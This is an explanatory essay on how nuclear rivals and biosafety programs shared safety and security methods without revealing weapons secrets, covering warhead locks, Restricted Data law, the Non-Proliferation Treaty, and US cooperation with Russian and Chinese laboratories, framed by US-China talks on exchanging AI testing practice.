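# Nuclear and biosafety exchanges that shared safety methods without revealing weapons secrets

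## Safety methods, security methods and weapons secrets

Since the 1960s, nuclear rivals have occasionally helped each other keep their weapons under control. American officials described warhead locks to the Soviet Union. American and Russian weapons scientists later worked together on guarding nuclear material, American laboratories had contacts with Chinese laboratories, and Western governments paid for safer work at institutes that had once made biological weapons for the Soviet Union. In each case, weapons experts had to explain how to keep weapons safe and secure without revealing how to build them.

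The problem returned in a new form in November 2026, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange good practice on testing advanced AI models, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Governments are most concerned with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something harmful, such as help make a weapon or break into a network. Such a test is only as good as its elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do.

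### Why help a rival, and why not

The main reason to help a rival protect its weapons is fear that its poor safeguards could endanger other countries. If a warhead went off by accident at an airbase during a crisis, the government that owned it might mistake the explosion for an enemy strike and retaliate. A missile launched by a rogue commander would look the same to the target country as one launched on orders.

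Theft is a separate worry because the thief may have no quarrel with the state he steals from. Plutonium from a badly guarded storeroom in one country could end up in a bomb in another. Bessent applied a version of this argument to AI in May 2026. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him on a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. He also said that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. This remark concerns bargaining strength, and perhaps how much Washington could safely reveal, but the danger from a stolen model is much the same whichever country leads.

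But a shared interest does not guarantee cooperation. By July 2026, rivalry had derailed official US–Chinese work on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a US non-profit that still brings experts from the two countries together.

The best-known argument against helping a rival secure its weapons is that it may then take more risks, as a driver who feels protected may drive faster. A state that fears losing control of its weapons has reason to keep only a few, in central storage, perhaps with the parts held separately. With good locks it can hand assembled warheads to units in the field, keep more of them ready, and make threats with more confidence. Each warhead is then safer, but the arsenal as a whole may be more dangerous. The strength of this argument depends on what the rival would have done without help. If its missiles are already on alert, better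 locks remove a risk and add little to the threat. If it is still hesitating over whether to deploy, help could lead it to do so.

Safety help can also look like approval. If a government spends ten years warning a country not to build a bomb, then sends engineers to make the bomb safer once it exists, other countries considering a bomb may conclude that the punishment will not last. The usual answer is that refusing help does not remove the existing bombs. That is true, but it does not address the risk that helping will encourage other countries to build their own.

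The remaining objection, and the one that shaped the exchanges most, is that safety help gives away secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) used the history of warhead locks to present both sides. The United States may again want its competitors to be safer for its own sake, but making Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable. RAND suggested that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. But if a rival's engineers do not know how to do something, an agreed protocol will not teach them.

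### Seatbelts and automatic braking

Nuclear safety means preventing accidental detonation or release. Nuclear security means preventing theft, sabotage or unauthorized use. English speakers often confuse the two, and Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan*, for both. Weapons secrets are a separate category, covering information that would help someone design, build, defeat or improve a weapon.

In a car, the seatbelt is a safety device, the ignition key is a security device, and the engine design is a secret the manufacturer keeps from competitors. A carmaker could fully explain its seatbelts to a rival without revealing anything about the engine.

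Automatic braking is harder to share. A braking system has to detect an obstacle, judge the closing speed and take over the brakes, so explaining how to make it work well means explaining much of how the car works. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies why states share some nuclear safety technologies and withhold others, has used this contrast between the two devices.

Nuclear methods also differ in how much they reveal about what they protect. Fences, cameras, container seals and scales that show whether any plutonium is missing reveal little, much like seatbelts. Specialists call these methods material protection, control and accounting, and they work much the same whatever the guarded material is for. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that blocks use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. The idea is easy to explain, but the details reveal more,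 because a lock that a thief cannot simply bypass has to be part of the weapon. Safety features that are part of the warhead's design reveal the most, because an engineer cannot fully explain why a warhead will not detonate in a fire without saying something about what does make it detonate.

The word "defeat" in the definition of weapons secrets is also relevant here because the details of a lock can help someone break it. A state may therefore guard those details even when they don't reveal how the bomb works.

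Secrecy got in the way of safety inside the American bomb project before any foreign government was involved. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project, insisted that each person receive only the information needed for his own job. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers were about to handle solutions of highly enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the plant's staff learned of the hazard only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit and the rule was not followed. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American nuclear secrecy, also gives a later account in which the staff already knew that a chain reaction was possible, had designed their equipment with that in mind, and would have been safe with the original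 design. Even in that account, the plant adopted a larger safety margin that the visitor suggested, and it got that advice by luck.

### Restricted Data

American nuclear secrecy began with physicists. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré then at Columbia University, pressed colleagues to hold back results on nuclear fission. He failed at first, largely because the leading French group would not agree, but in 1940 American scientists began to withhold papers. One withheld paper reported how weakly carbon absorbs neutrons, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, their program might have gone quite differently had they read the American result.

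The paper on carbon is a useful case because it reports a measurement of a common material, and nothing in it looks like a weapon. The episode also exposed a weakness of secrecy, since a Russian specialist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have left basic scientific information free and restricted the related technical information. One witness told the Senate committee that in his experience the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". While Congress was still deliberating, news broke of Soviet atomic espionage in the United States and Canada. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 dropped the distinction and placed nearly all of this information in a new controlled category called Restricted Data.

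The current definition of Restricted Data comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The department's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* justifies a separate regime on the grounds that nuclear weapons are so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread takes extraordinary measures.

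Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but any fact that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Specialists call such facts "born classified". The rule applies even to information the government does not own, so a physicist working alone with no clearance can generate Restricted Data, and from then on may not pass it to anyone without authorization.

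The U.S. government has sometimes restricted nuclear information in private hands. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear program, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over a hydrogen bomb article, then dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Since 1998 the Secretary of Energy or the deputy has had to decide personally, in writing, before privately generated information counts as Restricted Data. The first such decision came in June 2001 and covered a laser method for enriching uranium.

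American scientists who share Restricted Data with foreign colleagues risk criminal penalties. The section of the U.S. Code headed *Communication of Restricted Data* covers spoken information as well as documents, even if the person obtained the material lawfully. Someone who passes it on intending to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. According to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who only has reason to believe that a foreign nation will gain an advantage faces up to ten years. This complicates safety cooperation, because teaching a rival a safety method is meant to benefit the rival. Good intentions would be a weak defence if the method contained Restricted Data.

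Information received from other countries can also pose a classification problem. The 1954 Act contains a procedure for removing data about other countries' nuclear programs from the Restricted Data category, and *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* infers that such data must start out in it. On that reading, what a Russian designer tells an American about a Russian warhead may be secret under American law.

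The Act allows the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations only when specifically authorized, and authorized sharing must pose no "unreasonable risk" to the common defense and security. Most such arrangements were meant for friendly countries. Formerly Restricted Data, despite its name, is still secret. It mainly covers the military use of weapons rather than their design, and no official may give it to another country without a formal cooperation agreement.

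Declassification is the other route. In 1946 the Commission could release only information that would not adversely affect the common defense. In 1954 Congress loosened the standard to allow release that posed no "undue risk", and the U.S. Code also requires a continuous review to find information that meets the test. But declassified information is open to everyone, so a government that releases a safety method to share it with Moscow also releases it to governments it would never have chosen to help. Much of the practical work of an exchange therefore goes into finding subjects that can be discussed without Restricted Data, such as guards, seals and record-keeping.

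### The treaty rule

International law adds a limit that depends on who the rival is. Under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also promise not to assist a non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make or otherwise acquire such weapons.

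Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Soviet Union and China qualified. India and Pakistan tested later, so they are non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty despite their arsenals. The United States may therefore discuss warhead safety with Russia or China without running into the treaty's ban on assistance, while the same discussion with Pakistan raises a legal question.

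The treaty contains no exception for safety help, so whether it permits such help is not obvious. Advice on fencing a storehouse, or a lock for a finished warhead, is hard to describe as help in manufacturing a weapon. A design change that makes a warhead safe enough to deploy is closer to prohibited help. A cautious government lawyer can cite the words "in any way" as grounds to refuse, and so can a government that would rather not help for political reasons.

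### Pathogens

Biology has a similar pair of terms. Biosafety protects people and the environment from accidental exposure to pathogens, through measures such as sealed cabinets, protective suits and filtered air. Biosecurity protects pathogens and related knowledge from theft or misuse, and includes locked freezers, inventories and checks on who may enter the laboratory. As with nuclear weapons, the equipment is easier to share than the knowledge around it. An experiment on how a virus spreads may help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and scientists call such work dual-use research.

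Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, written in the early 2000s, describes the two Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes ever to set up a program restricting the spread of information. The government can classify its own biological work, but an official has to decide to do so case by case. A university laboratory's findings do not become secret simply because of their subject.

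Ownership is probably part of the explanation. According to the same history, the American government for years owned essentially all the country's fissionable material and controlled everything from the uranium mine to the finished weapon, so almost every new fact about atomic energy arose inside a secret program anyway. Biology was never centralized in this way. Its researchers work in universities, hospitals and companies all over the world, and the pathogens mostly come from nature. A law that made findings about dangerous microbes secret from the moment of discovery would also have hidden them from the doctors who treat the infections.

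So scientists do most of the screening. In August 2002 the American Society for Microbiology began checking papers submitted to its journals for information that could be misused. American physicists had done much the same in June 1940, when Gregory Breit's committee started reviewing papers on fission before publication. The Army took over the uranium work in 1942, and Congress wrote the secrecy into law in 1946. No agency took over microbiology, and a microbiologist who visits a foreign laboratory relies on export rules and her own judgment.

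## Warhead locks: described to the Soviet Union, withheld from China and Pakistan

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear warheads, are useful for comparing recipients because American officials had to decide more than once whether to share them. The United States told the Soviet Union about the locks in the early 1960s. It later turned down China's requests for help with them, and after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American officials and scientists argued over whether to help there too. The Soviets probably heard much less in 1962 than China wanted twenty or thirty years later, which explains a good part of why the American responses differed.

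### Where the locks came from

The physicist Harold Agnew, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1970s, claimed the idea as his own in a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. Around 1960 he toured bases in Europe with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear program. NATO allies, including West Germany, kept aircraft there on five minutes' notice with American nuclear bombs already attached. One American soldier with a rifle guarded the bombs. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes, and the conversation convinced him that the arrangement was ridiculous.

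Agnew suggested putting a coded electronic lock inside the bomb. Don Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the engineering for American warheads, got his colleagues to build a demonstration unit. The unit was faulty, and in rehearsal the wrong lights kept coming on. The two men rewrote their commentary to match the lights and showed the unit to the committee without mentioning the fault.

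The armed forces strongly opposed the lock. Officers took it as a sign that civilians did not trust them, and they worried that the code might not arrive in a war. Agnew remembered one exception, Air Force Major General John D. Stevenson, who saw that the lock would give him more freedom. "I can deploy with weapons, disperse my forces," Agnew recalled him saying, whereas without the lock he had to keep the weapons in storage. Decades later, American officials did not want Pakistan to have such locks for much the same reason, that they would make it easier to disperse its weapons.

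### Telling Moscow

President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The Pentagon helped get a press article about the locks published. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed them in a speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The locks also came up at two meetings in 1963, one in Chicago and one held by Pugwash, a network of scientists and public figures who meet informally across political divides to reduce the risk of war.

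Through these channels Soviet officials and scientists could learn that the locks existed, what they were for, and that Washington thought them worth the trouble, but they did not get a design. RAND describes the United States as sharing "technology" with its main rival, which makes the transfer sound larger than it was. An engineer who knows that a bomb can carry a coded lock still has to build one that survives rough handling, opens when it should, and resists a thief with tools and time. The information was still useful to anyone in Moscow who wanted such locks, because they could now point out that the Americans had accepted the military drawbacks of having them.

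Publicizing the locks also avoided most of the obstacles described in the previous section. A speech cleared for the public contains no Restricted Data, so nobody needed a cooperation agreement. No Soviet official had to ask for help or admit that a Soviet commander might fire without orders. The concept alone was of little use to someone trying to break an American lock. The drawback was that Chinese officials could read about the locks too.

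Western specialists later concluded that the Soviet Union fitted coded locks to its weapons. Los Alamos scientists seem to have assumed this by 1994, when they guessed that Russia might have helped China with locks, which would probably have required Russian experience with them. The evidence that American publicity led the Soviet Union to adopt locks is weaker. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about officers with nuclear weapons, and the Cuban crisis had just given them another. The speech and the meetings may have hastened a decision that Moscow would have made anyway.

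### The request Agnew carried home

China's first known request came through Agnew, who had left Los Alamos in 1979 to run General Atomics, a private nuclear company. He went to China around 1980 to lecture at Fudan University in Shanghai, and agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in the far west. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) dates the second trip to 1982, which fits Agnew's memory of returning two years after the first. He travelled as a private citizen, walked through the test tunnels and stayed on the military base. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he usually answered that he didn't remember.

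Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Agnew took a Chinese request for help with permissive action links back to Washington. Hecker says that Department of Energy officials refused because, they said, the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

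The reason Hecker gives for the refusal is odd, because the treaty counted China as a nuclear-weapon state even before it joined in 1992, and the ban on assistance does not cover such states. Agnew's interview suggests that two refusals, more than twenty years apart, may have been confused in the retelling. The treaty ruling he describes there concerned India and Pakistan, and he had heard about it only that summer, in 2005. He said his hosts in China were interested in the locks and that he had suggested helping them. Hecker may, however, have had a fuller account from Agnew himself. If officials did cite the treaty in the 1980s, they seem to have misread it.

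Agnew also insisted that the locks were not classified at the time. This is plausible for the basic idea, which had been in print for twenty years. Chinese weapons scientists read almost everything that appeared in print. After a parachute failed in one of their tests, Agnew mailed an American reference book on parachutes to the program's head designer, who replied that he already had a newer edition.

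Another of Agnew's stories suggests why China asked for help with something it could read about. His hosts once wanted to know the formula for "skinny steel", a phrase they had found in a laboratory bulletin. The bulletin described American bombs being lowered on a skinny steel tower, and they had taken the phrase for the name of a special alloy. A minute's conversation cleared up the misunderstanding. Similarly, an engineer who has collected everything published on a lock may still not know why its designers made the choices they did, which attempts failed, or what to test for. Such know-how, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down, is called tacit knowledge. It is unclear from the surviving accounts exactly what China wanted in 1982, but if it already had the published idea, it was probably asking for tacit knowledge.

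### China asks again in the 1990s

In June 1990 the Los Alamos physicist John Hopkins led a small party to Lop Nur that included three people who worked in American nuclear intelligence. Their Chinese hosts knew this, but when Terry Hawkins, one of the three, tried to pace out the length of a test tunnel, the general escorting him offered to tell him the distance. If the visitors did not ask the right questions, their hosts hinted at better ones. Hopkins told Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Chinese clearly wanted to work together and the Americans were not interested. Hawkins thought China was then so far behind that it would have gained much more than the United States from any collaboration.

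In 1994, scientists from the Chinese weapons program raised the possibility of working with Los Alamos on nuclear weapons safety and security. That May, Hecker and his colleagues prepared a white paper on cooperation for Charles Curtis, the Under Secretary of Energy. It concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, which requires that an accidental detonation of the high explosive at any single point not produce a significant nuclear yield. They also did not seem to use insensitive high explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident. A mistake by the crew is much more dangerous with such a warhead because the design gives little protection against it.

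This was a sensible argument for helping China, and it was also useful intelligence, because American weapons scientists had learned from friendly conversations where a rival's warheads were weak. Chinese officials feared this kind of exposure. They had been glad to show Hopkins what they could do, which he understood as a form of deterrence, but a state cannot get much useful advice on its warheads without describing their weaknesses.

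That fear may explain why warhead safety was missing from a memo Hecker's hosts gave him when he visited China in October 1994. The memo listed eight areas for joint work, among them lasers, computational physics and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. Yet Hecker reported to Curtis that his hosts had shown particular interest in warhead safety, and he included it in his own recommendations. Perhaps the Chinese scientists were willing to raise the subject in conversation but did not want their names on a written request.

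The Americans feared that fully explaining how the locks worked would also teach Chinese engineers how to defeat them. The United States protected its own weapons, including those stationed abroad, with the same kind of lock, so sharing the wrong details could weaken its own security. Officials also worried about espionage, and that a lock design given to China might spread further because of Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

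Safety work could also help China build better weapons. In October 1994, Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, to improve safety. He learned only later that China had tested a device that same week. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose history of the Chinese tests Hecker cites, concludes that this test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. But safety was also a real aim. China said that a test in July 1996 had demonstrated the use of insensitive high explosives. The same short series of tests made Chinese warheads both safer and more capable, and an American who helped with one aim could not easily have avoided helping with the other.

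Washington did not have to settle the question. The State Department limited the new laboratory program to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and a group from six agencies oversaw the scientists' contacts. Hecker hoped that these easier projects would build enough trust to return to warhead safety. The Cox report, a congressional investigation of Chinese espionage, ended the program in 1999 before that could happen.

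The 1994 white paper contains speculation that Russia had by then helped China with permissive action links, but the evidence is thin. Hecker has found that Russian and Chinese weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and people on both sides told him of visits, but the joint experiment he describes from 1993 concerned sensors for measuring high pressures, not locks. If the speculation was right, the American refusal protected American secrets without keeping locks from China, which was a fairly good result for Washington. But Russian rather than American engineers would have learned how China controlled its weapons.

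### Pakistan after 1998

Pakistan was a legally harder case and possibly a more urgent one. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both. Agnew thought this was the wrong response. He would have told the two governments that they now had the responsibilities of nuclear powers, and a problem. He described the problem in an interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project: "You have a nuclear weapon but you don't have it. Some sergeant has it." He thought the danger was greatest in Pakistan.

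In July 2005 Agnew made his case to Linton Brooks, who headed the agency that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. Brooks told him that Department of Energy lawyers had ruled out such help as contrary to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agnew found this absurd because neither India nor Pakistan had signed the treaty, but the American promise not to assist non-nuclear-weapon states applies whether or not those states have joined. His stronger argument was that a lock is meant to prevent unauthorized use, though the lawyers could answer that engineers who fit a lock to a warhead would have to discuss the warhead.

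Besides the legal objection, according to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launch would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. This fear is hard to dismiss, because General Stevenson was enthusiastic about the first American locks and a Pakistani general might well have reasoned as he did. Whether Agnew or the policymakers had the better argument depends largely on whether Agnew's sergeant already had a complete weapon in the field, which Pakistan had strong reason to keep secret.

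The recipient of a lock also has reason to worry. A Pakistani officer offered an American lock would have had to ask whether the Americans had kept a way to disable the weapon. Inspecting the lock could not have settled this unless his engineers understood it as well as its makers did, in which case he would hardly have needed the help. Sharing only the idea of a coded lock avoids this risk, because the recipient's engineers build their own locks and know what is in them.

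### Why the answers differed

Jeffrey Ding explains these outcomes by the complexity of the device. Rivals can share the idea behind a simple safety or security technology through a speech or an article, even when they barely know each other. With a complex technology, the country sharing it has to pass on tacit knowledge, which takes repeated contact between technical experts who trust each other. Without that trust, the experts cannot judge what is safe to say, and governments will not allow the exchange. The last of Ding's four cases is Russia in the 1990s, when American and Russian laboratories worked on warhead safety under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement.

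| Recipient | What was at stake | Technical ties with American experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The idea of a coded lock | Thin, but an idea needed little | Shared |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security methods | Strong | Shared |
| China, 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security methods | Weak | Withheld |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Complex warhead safety and security methods | Weak | Withheld |

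This explanation fits the pattern and accounts for why the United States was more open with the Soviet Union in 1962 than with China in 1994, when relations were much better. China could also read everything the United States gave the Soviet Union.

RAND gives more weight to earlier contact, which it also counts among the reasons the Soviet case succeeded. Some evidence supports this. Soviet scientists joined the large Geneva conferences on peaceful atomic energy in 1955 and 1958, while scientists from the People's Republic of China attended neither. But Moscow would have learned of a public speech without the conferences, so contact probably mattered less for conveying the idea than for getting Soviet experts to take it seriously.

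RAND also argues that a lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing with China. Hecker's history makes that harder to accept for the 1990s. By 1994, Chinese physicists had been coming to Los Alamos for sixteen years, some for long research stays, and senior people from both weapons programs had toured each other's laboratories. The two sides had made a fair start if complex sharing required only contact. Washington caused some of the weakness in the relationship. The Department of Energy refused a Chinese request to visit the Nevada Test Site in February 1994, although China had shown Lop Nur to Hopkins four years earlier. Los Alamos also lost its close ties with Chinese weapons designers after the agencies narrowed the laboratory program.

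This matters for Ding's argument because technical trust may be partly a result of political decisions. Scientists come to trust each other by meeting, so when officials are unwilling to share and keep them apart, the scientists' lack of trust looks like the obstacle. Hecker had strong support from Curtis but found most of Washington worried about spying. By his account, the politics led to the weak ties between scientists.

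Political risk explains the Soviet case less well. The weeks after the Cuban missile crisis seem to have been among the worst times to help Moscow, yet McNaughton's speech did the administration little political harm, because nobody had to approve a transfer or defend one in Congress. This again suggests that the simplicity of the idea mattered more. An idea is easy to share, both politically and technically, because someone only has to say it in public.

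Law explains even less of the difference between the Soviet Union and China, since the treaty and the rules on Restricted Data treated the two alike. In the 1990s, the U.S. government wanted an exchange with Russia and made the legal arrangements for one. The treaty may have been decisive for Pakistan, but every other consideration also favored refusal, so it is impossible to say how much the law mattered.

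Proliferation risk is a stronger rival explanation, especially if it includes how much the recipient could learn. Hecker notes that the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China only 45 before the test ban, and that Americans dealt with the Russians as peers while China clearly had more to learn. A careless remark that probably told a Russian designer something he already knew might have saved a Chinese or Pakistani designer years of work, or ended up in a third country. Proliferation risk accounts for all four outcomes in Ding's table as well as his own explanation does, and it does not depend on trust.

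These four cases are not enough to choose between the two explanations. The United States helped the Soviet Union and later Russia, which were the same state under different governments and the only one whose weapons knowledge matched America's. It refused China and Pakistan, which had weaker ties with American experts and also more to learn. A better test would need a case that the table lacks, either a country that American weapons scientists trusted but that knew much less than they did, or an equal that they did not trust with a complex device.

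China's 1982 request, which is not in the table, comes closest to a further test of Ding's explanation. If Agnew was right that unclassified information would have been enough, Washington refused to share something simple, which Ding's explanation does not predict. If the Chinese already had the published idea and wanted engineers to help them build a lock, the refusal fits his explanation well. Agnew's interview and Hecker's history do not settle which was the case.

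## American and Russian weapons laboratories working together, 1988–2014

Russia received far more help than China or Pakistan. For about twenty-five years, American weapons scientists visited Russian nuclear sites, paid for alarms and equipment for guards, and discussed warhead safety with the people who had designed Soviet warheads. This cooperation began with two nuclear explosions in 1988, before the Soviet Union collapsed.

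### Two explosions in 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which barred underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, but by 1988 neither country had ratified it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all maintained that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test had broken the limit. The United States wanted to measure explosions at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into the ground near the nuclear device, the shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing shows the size of the explosion.

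The two governments settled the dispute over methods by trying them out. In May 1988, their foreign ministers signed the Joint Verification Experiment agreement in Moscow, under which each side would measure one explosion at the other's test site. An American crew set off the first, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August. The second followed in September at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set* reported that the Nevada explosion cost about $25 million and that the manager of the Energy Department's Nevada office told reporters its only purpose was to demonstrate the monitors.

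For the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to let the other's weapons scientists bring their own instruments onto its test site and measure the size of one of its explosions. The Americans flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to Semipalatinsk, and the Soviets let them bring their own drilling rig so that the hole would meet American specifications. Neither side had to show the other its nuclear device. A photograph published with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows specialists from both countries standing next to the closed test container before it was lowered into the shaft.

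The cables caused a subtler problem. Besides recording the shock wave, they would pick up electrical interference from the explosion, which the Soviet side worried could reveal something sensitive about the device. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalled that at first his colleagues could hardly explain the worry without giving away the secret. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need. Avrorin told the story in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), which collects the memories of people who ran the cooperation on both sides. American and Russian engineers later applied the same approach, removing everything a measurement does not need, to the information barriers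 described in the next section.

The treaty entered into force in 1990, so the experiment achieved its official purpose. Participants say the trust it built was more important. Avrorin remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who said he had imagined Soviet people quite differently and could no longer picture a war between the two countries. Such recollections are weak evidence, because they come from people who worked together for years afterward and had reason to remember the beginning fondly. The participants' later careers are better evidence. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy and signed the main agreement on warhead safety. Paul White of Los Alamos, who had met Soviet specialists while the two governments negotiated the experiment, later managed his laboratory's work with Russia. When a sensitive proposal came up in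 the 1990s, some of the people judging it already knew how their counterparts behaved around secret information.

### From physics to plutonium

After the August test, Hecker, the Los Alamos director, went to a Nevada steakhouse with the Soviet team. He later told Los Alamos National Laboratory that one of the visitors had said the two sides should be doing joint science instead of joint verification. In 1990 Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists to the closed cities where the Soviet Union designed its bombs, and his colleagues had proposals for joint research ready when the Americans arrived.

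Hecker then had to persuade his own government. According to Physics Today's review of his book *Doomed to Cooperate*, he won over Energy Secretary James Watkins in early December 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The directors of the laboratories at Sarov and Snezhinsk visited Livermore and Los Alamos in February 1992, and Hecker and the Livermore director, John Nuckolls, went to Russia two weeks later. Hecker (2017) recalls that Yuli Khariton, the scientific leader of the Soviet nuclear program, was waiting in the cold wind when he stepped off the plane at Sarov. Sandia's director had declined the trip because his invitation came late and the laboratory thought the political risk too high.

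The laboratories began with basic physics, including the behavior of matter at very high energy densities. Physicists could publish such results and meet as equals. But this work did not address Washington's main worry, the theft of nuclear material. Russia had inherited an estimated 603 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium that was vulnerable to theft, enough for almost 40,000 bombs. It was in forms that one or two people could carry, and most of it was not radioactive enough to be very dangerous to handle. The Soviet Union had relied on surveillance of nuclear workers and harsh penalties. By the early 1990s that system was breaking down, and workers were being paid late.

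In 1991 Congress created what became known as the Nunn–Lugar program, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the former Soviet states transport, store and dismantle their weapons safely. In the program's first laboratory projects, Sandia fired bullets at armored blankets for transporting warheads while a Russian delegation watched, and Sandia engineers worked with Russian colleagues on a container that could survive an accident while holding a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead.

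The container had to be the right size and cope with the heat from plutonium, so its designers needed to know something about Russian pits. This raised the classification problem on a small scale. Jerry Freedman of Sandia remembered the pits' size and heat as delicate subjects, and recalled that Rady Ilkaev, who led the Russian side, quickly identified the questions the design depended on and dismissed the rest.

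### What the Americans installed

The US Department of Energy began working with Russia on the security of nuclear material in 1993 and set up a formal program for material protection, control and accounting in 1995. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), an audit requested by Congress, gives the fullest account of the program's equipment.

A thief who works at the site is the hardest to stop, and the program gave priority to preventing theft by individual employees and small criminal groups over defending against heavily armed attackers. The first improvements to a building were usually quick and cheap. Workers bricked up windows, installed locks and stronger doors, and restricted access to the areas around the material. A new rule required two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material, so that a thief would need an accomplice. At Mayak, a major producer of plutonium for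 Russian weapons, the program placed interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium.

A seal on each container showed whether anyone had tried to open it, and a bar code let staff find and count containers quickly. Detectors at exits, called portal monitors, scanned people and vehicles for nuclear material. Cameras and motion sensors sent signals to a central alarm station. Guards at Russian Navy storage sites received helmets, bulletproof vests and a radio system.

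Because a thief could still alter the records, the accounting part of the program helped sites measure their material and enter the results in computer databases, so that a later inventory could reveal a loss. The Energy Department also helped build a national database, though by early 2001 only a fifth of the Russian sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to it. The department supported two training centers, one for accounting and one for physical protection, and a two-year graduate program in Moscow for site managers and security officials.

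In April 1993, twenty-five Russian specialists also toured American nuclear sites to see how the sites protected their material. Yuri Barmakov, who directed the Moscow weapons institute VNIIA, was surprised to find computers from the mid-1980s in a laboratory at Oak Ridge. When he asked why nobody had replaced them, his hosts said the computers worked well enough.

Security equipment such as portal monitors and seals can be explained without disclosing what it protects. A portal monitor detects radiation from uranium or plutonium, and a seal shows that someone has opened a container, not what was in it. Measurement comes closest to exposing weapons secrets, because radiation from a weapon part can reveal something about the part. The Americans needed to know what material a building held and in what form, but not how the material fitted into a weapon.

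Buying equipment did not ensure that anyone would use it properly. GAO's auditors visited nine sites and found problems at three. One site left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended all day so that employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did not respond when the auditors set off metal detectors. The third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but left some of them empty and kept material in the old ones.

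### Buildings the Americans could not enter

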